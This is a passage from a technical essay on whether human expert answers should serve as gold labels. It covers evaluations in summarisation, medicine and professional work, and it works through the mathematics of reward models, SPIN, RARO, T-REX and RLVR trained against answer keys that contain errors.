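Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because they asked for one overall preference, which fluent writing can sway. Their own data do not show this, because their annotators also gave an overall ranking and preferred the human summaries. Rating each quality first may have made those annotators more attentive to content. The tasks also differ, because GUMSum summaries average about 50 words and punctuation marks, which leaves little room for one to be much more informative than another,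 while summarising a very long document tests the ability to select the most informative content.

The use of crowdworkers is a weakness, given Reiter's warning. If some of them had language models do the rating, the study would partly be measuring what language models prefer. Liu and colleagues tested those preferences separately by having their five models act as judges, leaving out each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The models ranked the human summary above a given model's in 70% to 95% of cases. So cheating by crowdworkers is unlikely to have created the human advantage, though the crowd and the models could share a bias.

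To rule out that the models had seen the published summaries in training, Liu and colleagues had people write new reference summaries. The lead of human summaries over the models' in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

### Medicine

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations in which a patient or health worker asks a model for help. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation instead of an answer key. The rubric lists things a good reply should or should not do, with points for each. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. Because the rubric isn't tied to a particular reply, it can score a physician's reply the same way as a model's.

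OpenAI tested whether physicians could improve on models' replies. Some physicians wrote their own replies, with access to the web but not to AI tools. Others were given models' replies and tried to write something better. Physicians working alone scored lower than the models. Those given replies from models from around September 2024 improved on them, but those given replies from April 2025 models did not.

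Asking physicians to edit a model's replies tests the assumption behind an expert reference more directly than comparing their own answers with the model's. A physician who can see the model's reply only needs to find something wrong or missing in it. If the physician's corrections no longer raise the score, there is little reason to treat the edited version as better. But the result applies to average scores under these rubrics, and physicians may still have corrected some dangerous replies while making others slightly worse.

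One objection is that physicians do not normally write long replies to chat messages and may have been in a hurry. HealthBench Professional (Hicks and colleagues, 2026), which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, addressed part of this objection. Specialist physicians wrote the comparison answers with unlimited time and web access, and models still outscored them.

The meaning of such scores depends on the rubric. In an invented case, a man writes that his father's speech has suddenly become slurred and one arm is weak. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance immediately, 5 for asking him to note when the symptoms began, and 5 for warning him not to give his father food or drink. A physician replies, "This may be a stroke. Call an ambulance now," and earns 10 of the 20 points. A model gives the same instruction, adds the other two pieces of advice in a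 longer reply, and earns all 20. The longer reply is more complete, but a frightened reader might act faster on the short one, and the score would reflect this only if the rubric had a criterion for brevity.

A rubric therefore shows whether a reply contains what physicians consider important. A model can score higher than the physicians' own replies and still be judged by a physician's standard, because people can often recognise a good answer that they would not have written. But a rubric gives no credit for a useful point that its author did not think of, and it may not penalise a false statement that no criterion covers. An error in the rubric has the same effect as an error in an answer key. If the physician who wrote the rubric included outdated advice, a model that gives current advice instead loses points.

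The grader can also make mistakes. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about whether replies met the criteria about as often as physicians agreed with one another. This suggests that the grader applies the criteria reliably, but it is little evidence that the criteria are the right ones. The grader also scored OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI, unlike Liu and colleagues, did not use judges from other companies to offset any preference for familiar wording. However, a rubric with specific criteria leaves less room for such a preference than an overall ranking does.

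A good reply may also help a patient less than its score suggests. Reiter describes a 2026 trial in which language models responded well to health scenarios when given the full description, but did much worse when members of the public consulted them, often explaining the problem confusingly. A rubric applied to finished conversations measures the quality of the reply, not whether the patient ends up better off. This limitation also applies to physicians' written replies, so it weakens claims about the benefits of medical chatbots more than it supports using physicians' replies as gold labels.

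### Professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, extends the blind comparison to 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks from their own work and produced the required documents, spreadsheets or slides. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the expert's work with a model's, without knowing which was which, and rated the model's as better, as good or worse.

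The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The best figure in the ICLR 2026 conference version of the paper was about 74%. Because these figures include ties, a model equal to the expert would score above 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 lost the other 52.4% of comparisons, so the experts were ahead. The model that scored about 74% lost only about 26%, so it won more often than it lost unless ties made up almost half of all comparisons.

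If a developer had used the experts' work as the preferred answers in preference pairs, the labels would have agreed with the judges in 52.4% of comparisons with the 2025 model and about 26% with the later one. In the remaining cases, the labels would have been wrong or would have recorded a difference that the judges did not see.

A GDPval task comes with complete instructions and ends with one delivery. In most jobs, people also have to find out what the client wants, notice when the instructions are wrong, and revise the work after comments. The comparison doesn't test these skills, so it supports a narrower claim than that models can do 74% of professional work. The win rate also counts every loss equally. Reiter points out that a medical system that is right 99.9% of the time and harmful the rest of the time may be unacceptable. A win rate would not distinguish that system from one whose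 rare losses are harmless.

### Polish and accuracy

Models tend to write fluently and format documents neatly, which a judge can see at a glance. Checking a calculation or a legal citation takes much longer. If judges reward what they can see quickly, models will win comparisons in which the expert's answer is better.

There is some evidence of this. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1, which scored highest overall in the first GDPval results, was especially strong on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. In the GUMSum study, the small Llama model had the second-highest ratings for coherence and fluency and the lowest for consistency. The students chose it as the worst summary most often, so they did notice problems with many of its summaries. They still chose it as the best more often than they chose the average human summary.

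Other results suggest that judges are not so easily impressed by style. The crowdworkers in Liu and colleagues' study found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent than the human ones but still ranked the human ones higher. WMT annotators have to mark errors before they give a score, which focuses them on accuracy, and systems still beat many of the human references. If anything, that protocol may undervalue good style. Kocmi and colleagues note that literary translations received the highest scores in 2025, and suggest that a translation can be free of errors without capturing the author's voice. A human translator who took risks to reproduce that voice would gain little, and could lose points if an annotator mistook a free rendering for an error.

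The bias therefore depends on the judges' instructions as well as on the judges themselves. A model's win is most convincing when judges have checked the facts and recorded accuracy separately from style, as the Serbian researcher did with errors and idiomatic passages. An overall preference for a neat report is much weaker evidence, especially if the judge had no time to check its figures.

### What one paid expert can show

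The main objection to all these comparisons is that the human references are not the best that experts can do. Each reference is what one person or agency produced for a given fee in a given time. Kocmi and colleagues make this point about WMT's translations, which professionals produce without the editing that a sworn translation or a published novel receives. The Hindi reference of 2024 shows how poor such work can be, even when the supplier has vouched for it.

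The comparisons also put the expert at a disadvantage. WMT enters one human translation, or occasionally two, against many systems, and the headline result is whether any system won. GUMSum has five human writers, but the study averages them, which hides how good the best one is. Suppose that a model's summaries vary in quality exactly as a typical expert's do, and that there are no ties. The model will beat one randomly chosen expert half the time, but it will beat all five only one time in six, because each of the six summaries is equally likely to be the best. So even if a model writes as well as a typical expert, a panel that picked the best of five expert summaries would usually have a better one than the model's.

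How far extra effort would restore the human lead varies by field. In summarisation, newly written references increased the lead, but Liu and colleagues also mention an earlier study of news summaries in which judges found the models' summaries about as good as new references by freelance professionals. In medicine, specialists with unlimited time still lost to the model, although they were scored on a rubric rather than judged by other specialists who had examined their patients. WMT25 did not compare ordinary translations with carefully edited ones, so its results don't show whether a second translator's revision would have closed the 13-point gap in Russian.

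The objection is strong against the claim that models surpass human experts, but much weaker as a defence of the references. A developer scores or trains a model with the text in the dataset, even if the same translator could have written a better one with another week and a second reader. If qualified judges who don't know who wrote each answer prefer the model's, labelling the reference as better is a mistake, whether the expert was outclassed, underpaid or in a hurry. The reason matters when the developer decides what to do next, because more time or a second reader may improve a hurried reference, but not one that is already the best its author can do.

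## Reward models trained to prefer the reference

A developer who always labels the expert's answer as better mislabels every preference pair in which the model's answer is better. Random labelling errors make the reward model less confident, but it still scores the better answer higher. These errors always favour the expert, so the reward model learns to recognise experts' answers and penalises better answers that experts rarely write.

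### Random label errors

In the Bradley–Terry model, answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Training minimises the loss

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

averaged over all pairs. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

Suppose many people label the same pair and a share q of them prefer A. Let d = r(A) − r(B). The average loss is then −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d)). Its slope is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, or d = ln(q/(1 − q)). The reward model therefore learns a margin that reproduces the share of labels that favour A.

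If careful judges prefer A 90% of the time, the margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Now suppose that a fault in the labelling software flips 20% of the labels at random. The share in A's favour becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the margin falls to 1.05. The reward model is less sure about A but still prefers it. In general, if p is the true share and f the share of flipped labels, then q − 0.5 = (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5), so the better answer keeps its lead as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. A developer who knows f can even recover the true share, which here is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. Collecting more labels with the same fault won't restore the margin, but it will make the developer more certain of its sign.

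### Labels decided by source

If the expert's answer is always labeled as preferred, the labels are wrong exactly when the model's answer is better, so the errors are not random. To see what a reward model learns from such labels, let E(y) be the probability that an expert writes answer y to a given prompt, and M(y) the probability that the model does.

Take two particular answers, a and b. The expert writes a and the model writes b with probability E(a)M(b), and these pairs favour a. The reverse happens with probability E(b)M(a), and those pairs favour b. Among all pairs that contain both answers, the share in favour of a is

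E(a)M(b) / [E(a)M(b) + E(b)M(a)]

Dividing the top and bottom by E(a)M(b) turns this into σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s(y) = ln(E(y)/M(y)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the best-fitting reward for an answer is the logarithm of how often experts write it relative to the model, plus a constant that makes no difference. A classifier trained to predict from a single answer whether an expert or the model wrote it learns the same quantity. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a classifier that separates the answers in a dataset from a model's own.

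Suppose that there are two ways to answer a prompt. Experts give a standard answer 95% of the time and a superior one 5% of the time, while the model gives them 60% and 40% of the time. The superior answer gets a reward of ln(0.05/0.40), about −2.1, and the standard one gets ln(0.95/0.60), about +0.46. The pairs behind these numbers are:

| Expert's answer | Model's answer | Share of pairs | Effect of the label |
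|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 57% | None |
| Standard | Superior | 38% | Favours the standard answer |
| Superior | Standard | 3% | Favours the superior answer |
| Superior | Superior | 2% | None |

Only 38% of all the labels are wrong, but the errors all fall in the pairs that affect training. If they were random, they would be harmless. The 59% of pairs that contain the same answer twice have no effect on the reward model. Of the 41% that contain both answers, 93% (38 of 41) are labeled wrongly. More data of this kind would only strengthen the reward model's preference for the standard answer.

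The formula contains no term for quality. If the answer that the model gives 40% of the time were a mistake, it would get the same reward of −2.1, and the low reward would be correct. The recipe can therefore work well with a weak model, whose departures from the experts are mostly mistakes. But the formula would also give −2.1 to a harmless habit, such as opening with "Certainly!", if the model had it 40% of the time and experts 5%. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that treating all expert reasoning as positive and all model reasoning as negative "encourages style discrimination".

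A real reward model usually sees one expert answer to each prompt, so it cannot learn the frequencies for each prompt separately. It has to generalise from features that many answers share, such as length, phrasing and level of detail. If experts tend to leave dates out of their summaries and the model tends to include them, as with the bridge closure, the reward model will probably learn to give summaries with dates lower scores.

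### Self-play against the reference

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a training method built on this kind of labelling. SPIN starts with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of reference answers. The model writes its own answer to each prompt and is then trained to prefer the reference to that answer. The process repeats with new answers from the improved model.

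SPIN computes the reward for an answer y from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model. The reward is λ ln(p_new(y)/p_old(y)), where p_new(y) is the probability of y under the model being trained, p_old(y) is its probability under the previous round's model, and λ is a constant. Training with this reward in the Bradley–Terry loss raises the probability of the reference relative to the model's own answer.

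SPIN assumes that the reference is better. Chen and colleagues report a "persistent quality gap" between the references and the model's answers, and illustrate it with a question about how people in Southampton commute. The reference says that it has no current data but that buses have historically been most popular. The model's answer gives figures that the model may have invented: 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. Preferring the reference seems right here, but SPIN applies the same label to all 50,000 prompts without checking any of them.

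The model's average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while training it further to imitate the same references brought almost no gain. After two rounds, SPIN also scored higher than a version of the model trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. However, the references came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, rather than from human experts. The experiment therefore shows that always preferring the reference can help a 7-billion-parameter model when the references probably come from stronger models, which is when the labels are most likely to be right.

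Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN settles only when the model produces each answer as often as the reference data do. At that point, any given answer is as likely to appear as the reference as it is to appear as the model's own attempt, so the labels no longer favour any answer. If the training in each round is ideal, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

p_old(y) × (E(y)/p_old(y))^(1/λ)

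Applied to the example above, this formula gives the following shares for the superior answer:

| λ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.4% | 40% | 0.4% |

With λ at 1 or 2, the model unlearns most of its better answers and ends up at or near the experts' 5%. With λ at 0.5, it overshoots and then swings back and forth indefinitely. A model that started at 1% would also move towards 5%, which would be an improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model, and suggest a changing target as a way past it.

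"Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models" compares its method, SPIN, to AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero could win games against its earlier versions. SPIN always treats the reference as better than the model's answer, so the model is never rewarded for writing a better answer than the reference.

### Why SPIN becomes unstable

Later work found that SPIN's gains do not always last. When Wang and colleagues ran it for five rounds on Mistral-7B, the average score on ten benchmarks started at 48.4, peaked at 49.3 in the third round and then fell to 48.6. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the five scores were 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7.

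Their explanation is that the loss depends only on the gap between two rewards. If the model's answer is identical to the reference, the gap is zero and the loss is the same whatever the model's parameters are. Two long answers rarely match word for word, so a more common problem may be that, as the model's answers come to resemble the references, the labels carry less information and training increasingly follows chance differences.

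The gap between the rewards of the reference and the model's answer can also widen while both rewards fall. Wang and colleagues found that SPIN reduced the probability of the references, but reduced the probability of the model's answers even faster. Their alternative, SPACE, separately raises the reward of references and lowers the reward of the model's answers. Its average score rose in every round and reached 52.4.

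Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, found a similar pattern with a different starting model, where SPIN's score peaked at 41.1 in the third round and ended at 40.6. They also point out that SPIN's reward depends on how much more probable an answer has become since the previous round, whereas a model generates text according to current probabilities. After the second round of training, nearly half of the examples they analysed had a higher reward but a lower probability.

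Their version, T-SPIN, removes the comparison with the previous round from the reward. It also adds a second preference, for the model's current answers over the initial model's, which still provides a signal when the current answers are close to the references. T-SPIN's average rose to 43.5 over five rounds. With 50,000 references, it reached 42.6 after two rounds, slightly above the 42.0 from plain imitation with 200,000.

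Neither repair raises the limit that the reference data sets on the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that SPACE converges to the distribution of the reference data and stays there, so it would reduce the superior answer's share to 5% more reliably than SPIN does. T-SPIN's extra preference assumes that training has improved the model. If training has instead cut the superior answer's share from 40% to 16%, the extra labels will tend to reward that drop.

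### A critic that looks for the expert

SPIN compares fixed pairs of answers. *Escaping the Verifier*, by Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, introduces RARO, which instead trains a critic alongside the policy. RARO is meant for tasks such as analytical writing, where developers have many expert answers but no automatic check. The paper appeared in November 2025 and was presented at ICML in 2026.

One language model acts as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer next to an expert's, reasons about both, and either chooses one or declares a tie. The critic gets 1 point for choosing the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 point if the critic chooses the policy's answer. In the mathematics experiments, a tie gives the critic 0.55 points and the policy 0.6. The critic therefore does best to declare a tie unless it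 is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's.

The tie option matters because the critic's task gets harder as the policy improves. Without the option, a critic that cannot tell the answers apart has to guess, and the policy receives random rewards. During training on mathematics, the critic came to declare a tie about 70% of the time. Removing the option lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, though each figure has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Half of the critic's practice pairs come from a store of earlier answers. Without it, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten.

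Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using versions of the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems. For the poetry task, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one. GPT-5 also judged whether a model's poem was better than the published one. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the percentage of wins for poetry:

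| Task and model size | Starting model | Imitation | DPO, expert preferred | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 34.2 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
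| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO did better than imitation and DPO on every task, and on Countdown it came close to RLVR, which can check each answer automatically. On DeepMath, DPO with the expert's answer always preferred made the two larger models worse than they were before training. This is not clear evidence against the labels, because Cai and colleagues removed the worked reasoning from DeepMath's reference answers, so imitation and DPO may have taught the models to skip reasoning they needed.

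RARO's success on Countdown and DeepMath depends on the expert answers being correct, or at least being treated as correct by the test, and on the critic being able to work out which answer is right. In one example, the critic computes the value of both expressions and finds that only one equals 24. So when the policy is wrong, looking for the expert's answer is the same as looking for the correct one, and when both are right, the critic can declare a tie.

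### Can RARO pass its experts?

The theory behind RARO suggests that the method cannot train a model to give better answers than the experts. Cai and colleagues derive it from the goal of making the experts' answers as probable as possible, and a model achieves that goal by giving each answer as often as the experts do.

The example with two answers shows how the critic enforces this. Suppose that the critic has learned how often experts and the model write each answer. When it sees the standard answer next to the superior one, it should choose the standard one as the expert's, because it will be right 93% of the time. When both answers are the same, it should declare a tie. The policy's average rewards are then:

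- for the standard answer, 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.62
- for the superior answer, 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

The policy gets about twenty times as much reward for the standard answer, so it will write the superior one less often. This pressure stops when the policy writes the superior answer about 5% of the time, because then neither answer helps the critic identify its author.

The same would happen if the 5% answer were a mistake that experts sometimes make. If the policy never made that mistake, a critic comparing a correct answer with a faulty one would identify the faulty one as the expert's. The critic would be rewarded for choosing the faulty answer, and the policy could get more reward by sometimes copying the mistake.

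In practice, a critic may not learn its task this well. It starts as an ordinary language model with its own judgments about what is right, and its prompts tell it to pick the correct mathematical answer or to compare two poems as an expert critic would. Experts' mistakes are also rare and hard to predict. If the critic keeps choosing correct answers even when the expert was wrong, the policy gets full reward for being right in those cases. RARO could then surpass its experts, but only because the critic had not learned to prefer the experts' wrong answers, as its reward trains it to do.

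The experiments do not settle the question. GPT-5 wrote the "expert" solutions for Countdown, and Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve, so every expert solution is correct and no policy could score higher. On DeepMath, the same reference answers serve as demonstrations and as the answer key, so a model that corrected one of them would be marked wrong.

Poetry is the only task on which a model could have beaten its experts, and the best model lost 75% of the comparisons there. That is a large improvement over imitation, which won 5.9%, but it doesn't show that the model has overtaken published poets. GPT-5's judgement is also imperfect. It wrote each prompt from the published poem, which gives that poem an advantage in fitting the prompt, and it may recognise well-known poems. It may also have the opposite bias and prefer the style of machine-written poems.

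The win rates also indicate that labels favoring the reference become less accurate as the model improves. Going by GPT-5's judgments, labeling the published poem as better would have been wrong in about 1% of comparisons with the starting 7B model and 25% of comparisons with the trained one. If the model won more than 50% of comparisons, most of the labels would be wrong. In some kinds of open-ended work, models already outscore experts, so most of the labels would be wrong from the start of training.

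Training was less stable on poetry than on mathematics. The rewards of both the policy and the critic rose and fell repeatedly, although the policy's poems improved overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of this instability may reflect real disagreement about what makes a poem good. The trained critic was also less useful for poetry. When it chose the best of 16 answers from the 7B model, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The win rate for poems did not change from 25.0% when the critic chose among several by the 7B model, though it rose from 17.2% to 21.9% for the 3B model.

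### Labelling by final answer instead of author

Fanconi and colleagues try to stop the reward model from relying on style. In their method, R-AIRL, the positive examples are all the expert solutions plus any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert. The negative examples are the model's other solutions plus copies of expert solutions into which they inserted errors. Both groups contain text by experts and by the model, so the reward model cannot separate them by authorship alone.

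They compared R-AIRL with imitation for three models on three sets of questions. They tried three versions of the reward, which score a solution at its end, at intervals or at every word fragment. With the best version chosen for each combination of model and question set, R-AIRL did better than imitation in seven of nine. Choosing the version after seeing the results overstates R-AIRL's advantage, because scores vary widely between versions. On GSM8K, the 7B Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8% when the reward model scored only the end of each solution and 38.4% when it scored every fragment, while imitation gave 70.1%.

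This approach allows a model's solution to be clearer than the expert's and still count as positive. But it uses the expert's final answer as an answer key, so errors in the key are again a problem. If the expert's answer is wrong, the expert's solution becomes a positive example and a correct solution by the model becomes a negative one. Fanconi and colleagues describe the supervision as intentionally weak and accept that it can overlook hidden errors or penalise partly correct reasoning. The approach also needs a final answer to compare, so it cannot be used for a poem or a report.

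### Ranking the experts' answers against each other

A program trained on demonstrations can outperform the demonstrators. T-REX (Brown et al., 2019) learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but both items in each pair are demonstrations. On several Atari games and simulated robot tasks, programs trained with the learned reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

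Suppose three people play a game in which a character runs to the right, and they reach 100, 200 and 300 metres. A program that imitates them will aim for 300 metres at most. A reward model trained on a ranking of their runs can learn that further is better, and a program that follows this reward can run 1,000 metres.

The ranking also solves the problem in the two-answer example. If a developer pairs the experts' answers at random, 9.5% of the pairs will contain one standard and one superior answer. A competent judge will always prefer the superior answer in these pairs, so it gets the higher reward even though experts seldom write it. Experts wrote both answers, so the reward model can't tell them apart by their source. A policy trained on this reward could give the superior answer every time.

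This works only if someone can rank the experts' answers by quality, which brings back some of the annotation work that source-based labels avoid. The answers must also differ in quality. A superior answer that no expert has written would get a high reward only if the reward model had learned a more general feature that this answer shares with the experts' better ones.

Such a feature must also remain a sign of quality beyond the range of the demonstrations. It does in the running game, where the 1,000th metre counts as much as the 100th, but it often doesn't in writing. If the better expert reports happen to be more detailed, a reward model may learn that detail is good, and the policy may then produce reports that are far too long. A game's final score would reveal such a failure, but for reports, people would have to compare the new ones with the old ones.

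T-SPIN also ranks demonstrations of different quality when it prefers current answers to initial ones, using time in place of a judge. Brown and colleagues found that ranking by time can work for a learner that improves with practice. But T-SPIN still places the reference above both kinds of answer, so it lacks T-REX's ability to outperform the demonstrations.

### References as the right answer in reward-model tests

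Labels based on an answer's source can also distort tests of reward models. These tests usually present two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and count how often the reward model scores the chosen one higher. In RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, the mathematics subset pairs a human-written reference solution with a language model's solution that contains an error.

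These labels are mostly sound, because a correct solution should beat a faulty one. But the correct solution is always the human one, so a reward model could score well either by checking the mathematics or by preferring the style of human solutions. For example, human solutions are often terse, while language models tend to spell out each step.

Suppose that a reward model adds c points for a correct solution and h points for a human style. On this subset, its margin in favour of the chosen solution is c + h. Three such reward models would perform as follows:

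| Reward model | c | h | Margin on the benchmark | Margin between a correct and a faulty model solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the mathematics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises only human style | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks the mathematics but prefers model style | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The benchmark does not distinguish the first two reward models, and the third fails it. But when a developer uses a reward model to train a policy, the reward model mostly compares the policy's own answers with each other. If those answers share a style, h cancels out, so the third reward model is as good as the first and the second is useless.

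The subset also contains no model solution that is correct and better explained than the human one, so a high score is no evidence that a reward model would rate such a solution higher. A fairer test would pair correct and faulty solutions by the same author, or add human solutions with inserted errors and correct solutions by models, as Fanconi and colleagues do in training. A reward model that relied on human style would then lose marks whenever the human solution was faulty.

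## Reinforcement learning against an answer key that contains errors

If a test's answer key has a wrong entry, a model that answers that question correctly loses one mark. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the error also changes the model, because each training step makes answers that match the key more likely and others less likely.

### One training step

The most popular RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy first writes a group of answers, or rollouts, to the same question. The grader gives each rollout a reward r, which is 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it does not. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

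A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Finally, it adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect. Most versions also clip the update to limit how much one step can change the policy.

Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and gets it right seven times. The eighth rollout contains a mistake, and the key contains the same mistake. The table compares this wrong key with a correct one:

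| Rollouts | Reward, correct key | Advantage, correct key | Reward, wrong key | Advantage, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven correct | 1 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| One wrong | 0 | −2.65 | 1 | +2.65 |

With the wrong key, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or 0.33, so the mistaken rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = 2.65. The wrong key reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size.

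If k of the G rollouts match the key, each match gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k). A single match in a group of 16 gets √15, or 3.87. A policy that is nearly always right will rarely match a wrong key, but when it does, training strongly reinforces that rollout.

If none of the eight rollouts matches the key, all the rewards and advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question. If all eight were correct, the error in the key makes no difference, because a correct key would also have given them equal rewards. But if five were right and three were wrong, training with a correct key would have reinforced the five.

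### Active and inactive labels

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. Formally, a label is inactive only if the policy gives it zero probability. But a language model gives almost any answer some probability, so in practice the distinction depends on how often the wrong answer appears among the rollouts.

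If the policy gives the key's wrong answer to a question 2% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28% chance of containing that answer at least once. Over ten passes through the training data, the chance rises to 96% if the 2% rate stays constant. Training is therefore more likely to encounter a rare mistake shared by the policy and the key than a test that asks each question once.

Real answer keys probably contain both active and inactive errors. For a strong model, the impossible answer of −√2 in Humanity's Last Exam is probably inactive, while the failure to remove duplicates in BIRD is more likely to be active.

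Inactive labels waste training data. Yang and colleagues replaced some of the labels on 800 mathematics problems with text that the small model Qwen3-4B-Base was unlikely to produce, then trained the model on those problems. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 44.5% when a tenth of the labels were replaced, but only to 36.1% when half were, probably because the model could then learn from only about 400 problems.

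In another run with half of the labels wrong, Yang and colleagues tracked the share of training questions on which the model's most common answer was correct. Early in training, this share rose about as fast on mislabelled questions as on correctly labelled ones. The mislabelled questions fell behind only later. They call the early pattern "Early Correctness Coherence" and attribute it to the model using the same parameters for all questions. A step that improves the model's algebra on a correctly labelled question also helps it on a mislabelled question that needs the same algebra.

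They prove a simplified version of this. Let ρ be the share of wrong labels, and let G_c and G_n be the average size of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions. Let γ measure how much a step on a correctly labelled question helps on a mislabelled one. The net push towards the correct answer on a mislabelled question is then

γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

This is positive as long as ρ is below γG_c/(γG_c + G_n). If G_c and G_n are equal, the limit is 50% for γ = 1, 33% for γ = 0.5 and 9% for γ = 0.1. The proof also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. That holds on questions where the model is better than the key, but not where the key's answer is the model's most common mistake.

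### The sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask when errors in the reward merely slow training down and when they reverse it. They describe a grader by a single number:

J = TPR − FPR

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In the medical terms used earlier, J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. One that decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and one that is always wrong has a J of −1.

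Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, and η is the learning rate, then p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the probability of a wrong answer falls toward zero. If J is negative, it rises toward one, and if J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. In this model, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, so as long as J stays positive, noise only changes how long it takes to get there.

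Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Within the length of the experiment, noise also lowered the score the model reached, rather than only slowing training. At J = 0.3, the model scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on which kind of error was more common, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. These figures come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in RLVR.

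The same formula works for a single question. If the key is wrong, the grader accepts no correct answers, so the TPR is 0. The FPR is m, the share of the policy's wrong answers that match the key, so J = −m. J is 0 for an inactive label, where m = 0, and negative for an active one. In the example with eight rollouts, the only wrong answer matches the key, so J is −1. J/σ is then −1/0.33, or about −3.02, which matches the gap between −0.38 and +2.65.

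An average over the training data can hide this. Suppose 10% of the key is wrong, m is 0.5 on those questions, and the grader makes no other errors. The average J is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85

Training with this seemingly excellent grader still pushes the policy in the wrong direction on one question in ten. If J is −1 on a question, the equation is the mirror image of the one for a correct key, so the policy unlearns the right answer as fast as it would otherwise have learned it. But this analysis treats each question in isolation, and the shared parameters that Yang and colleagues describe can pull the policy back towards the right answer, at least early in training.

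### Claims that training tolerates wrong labels

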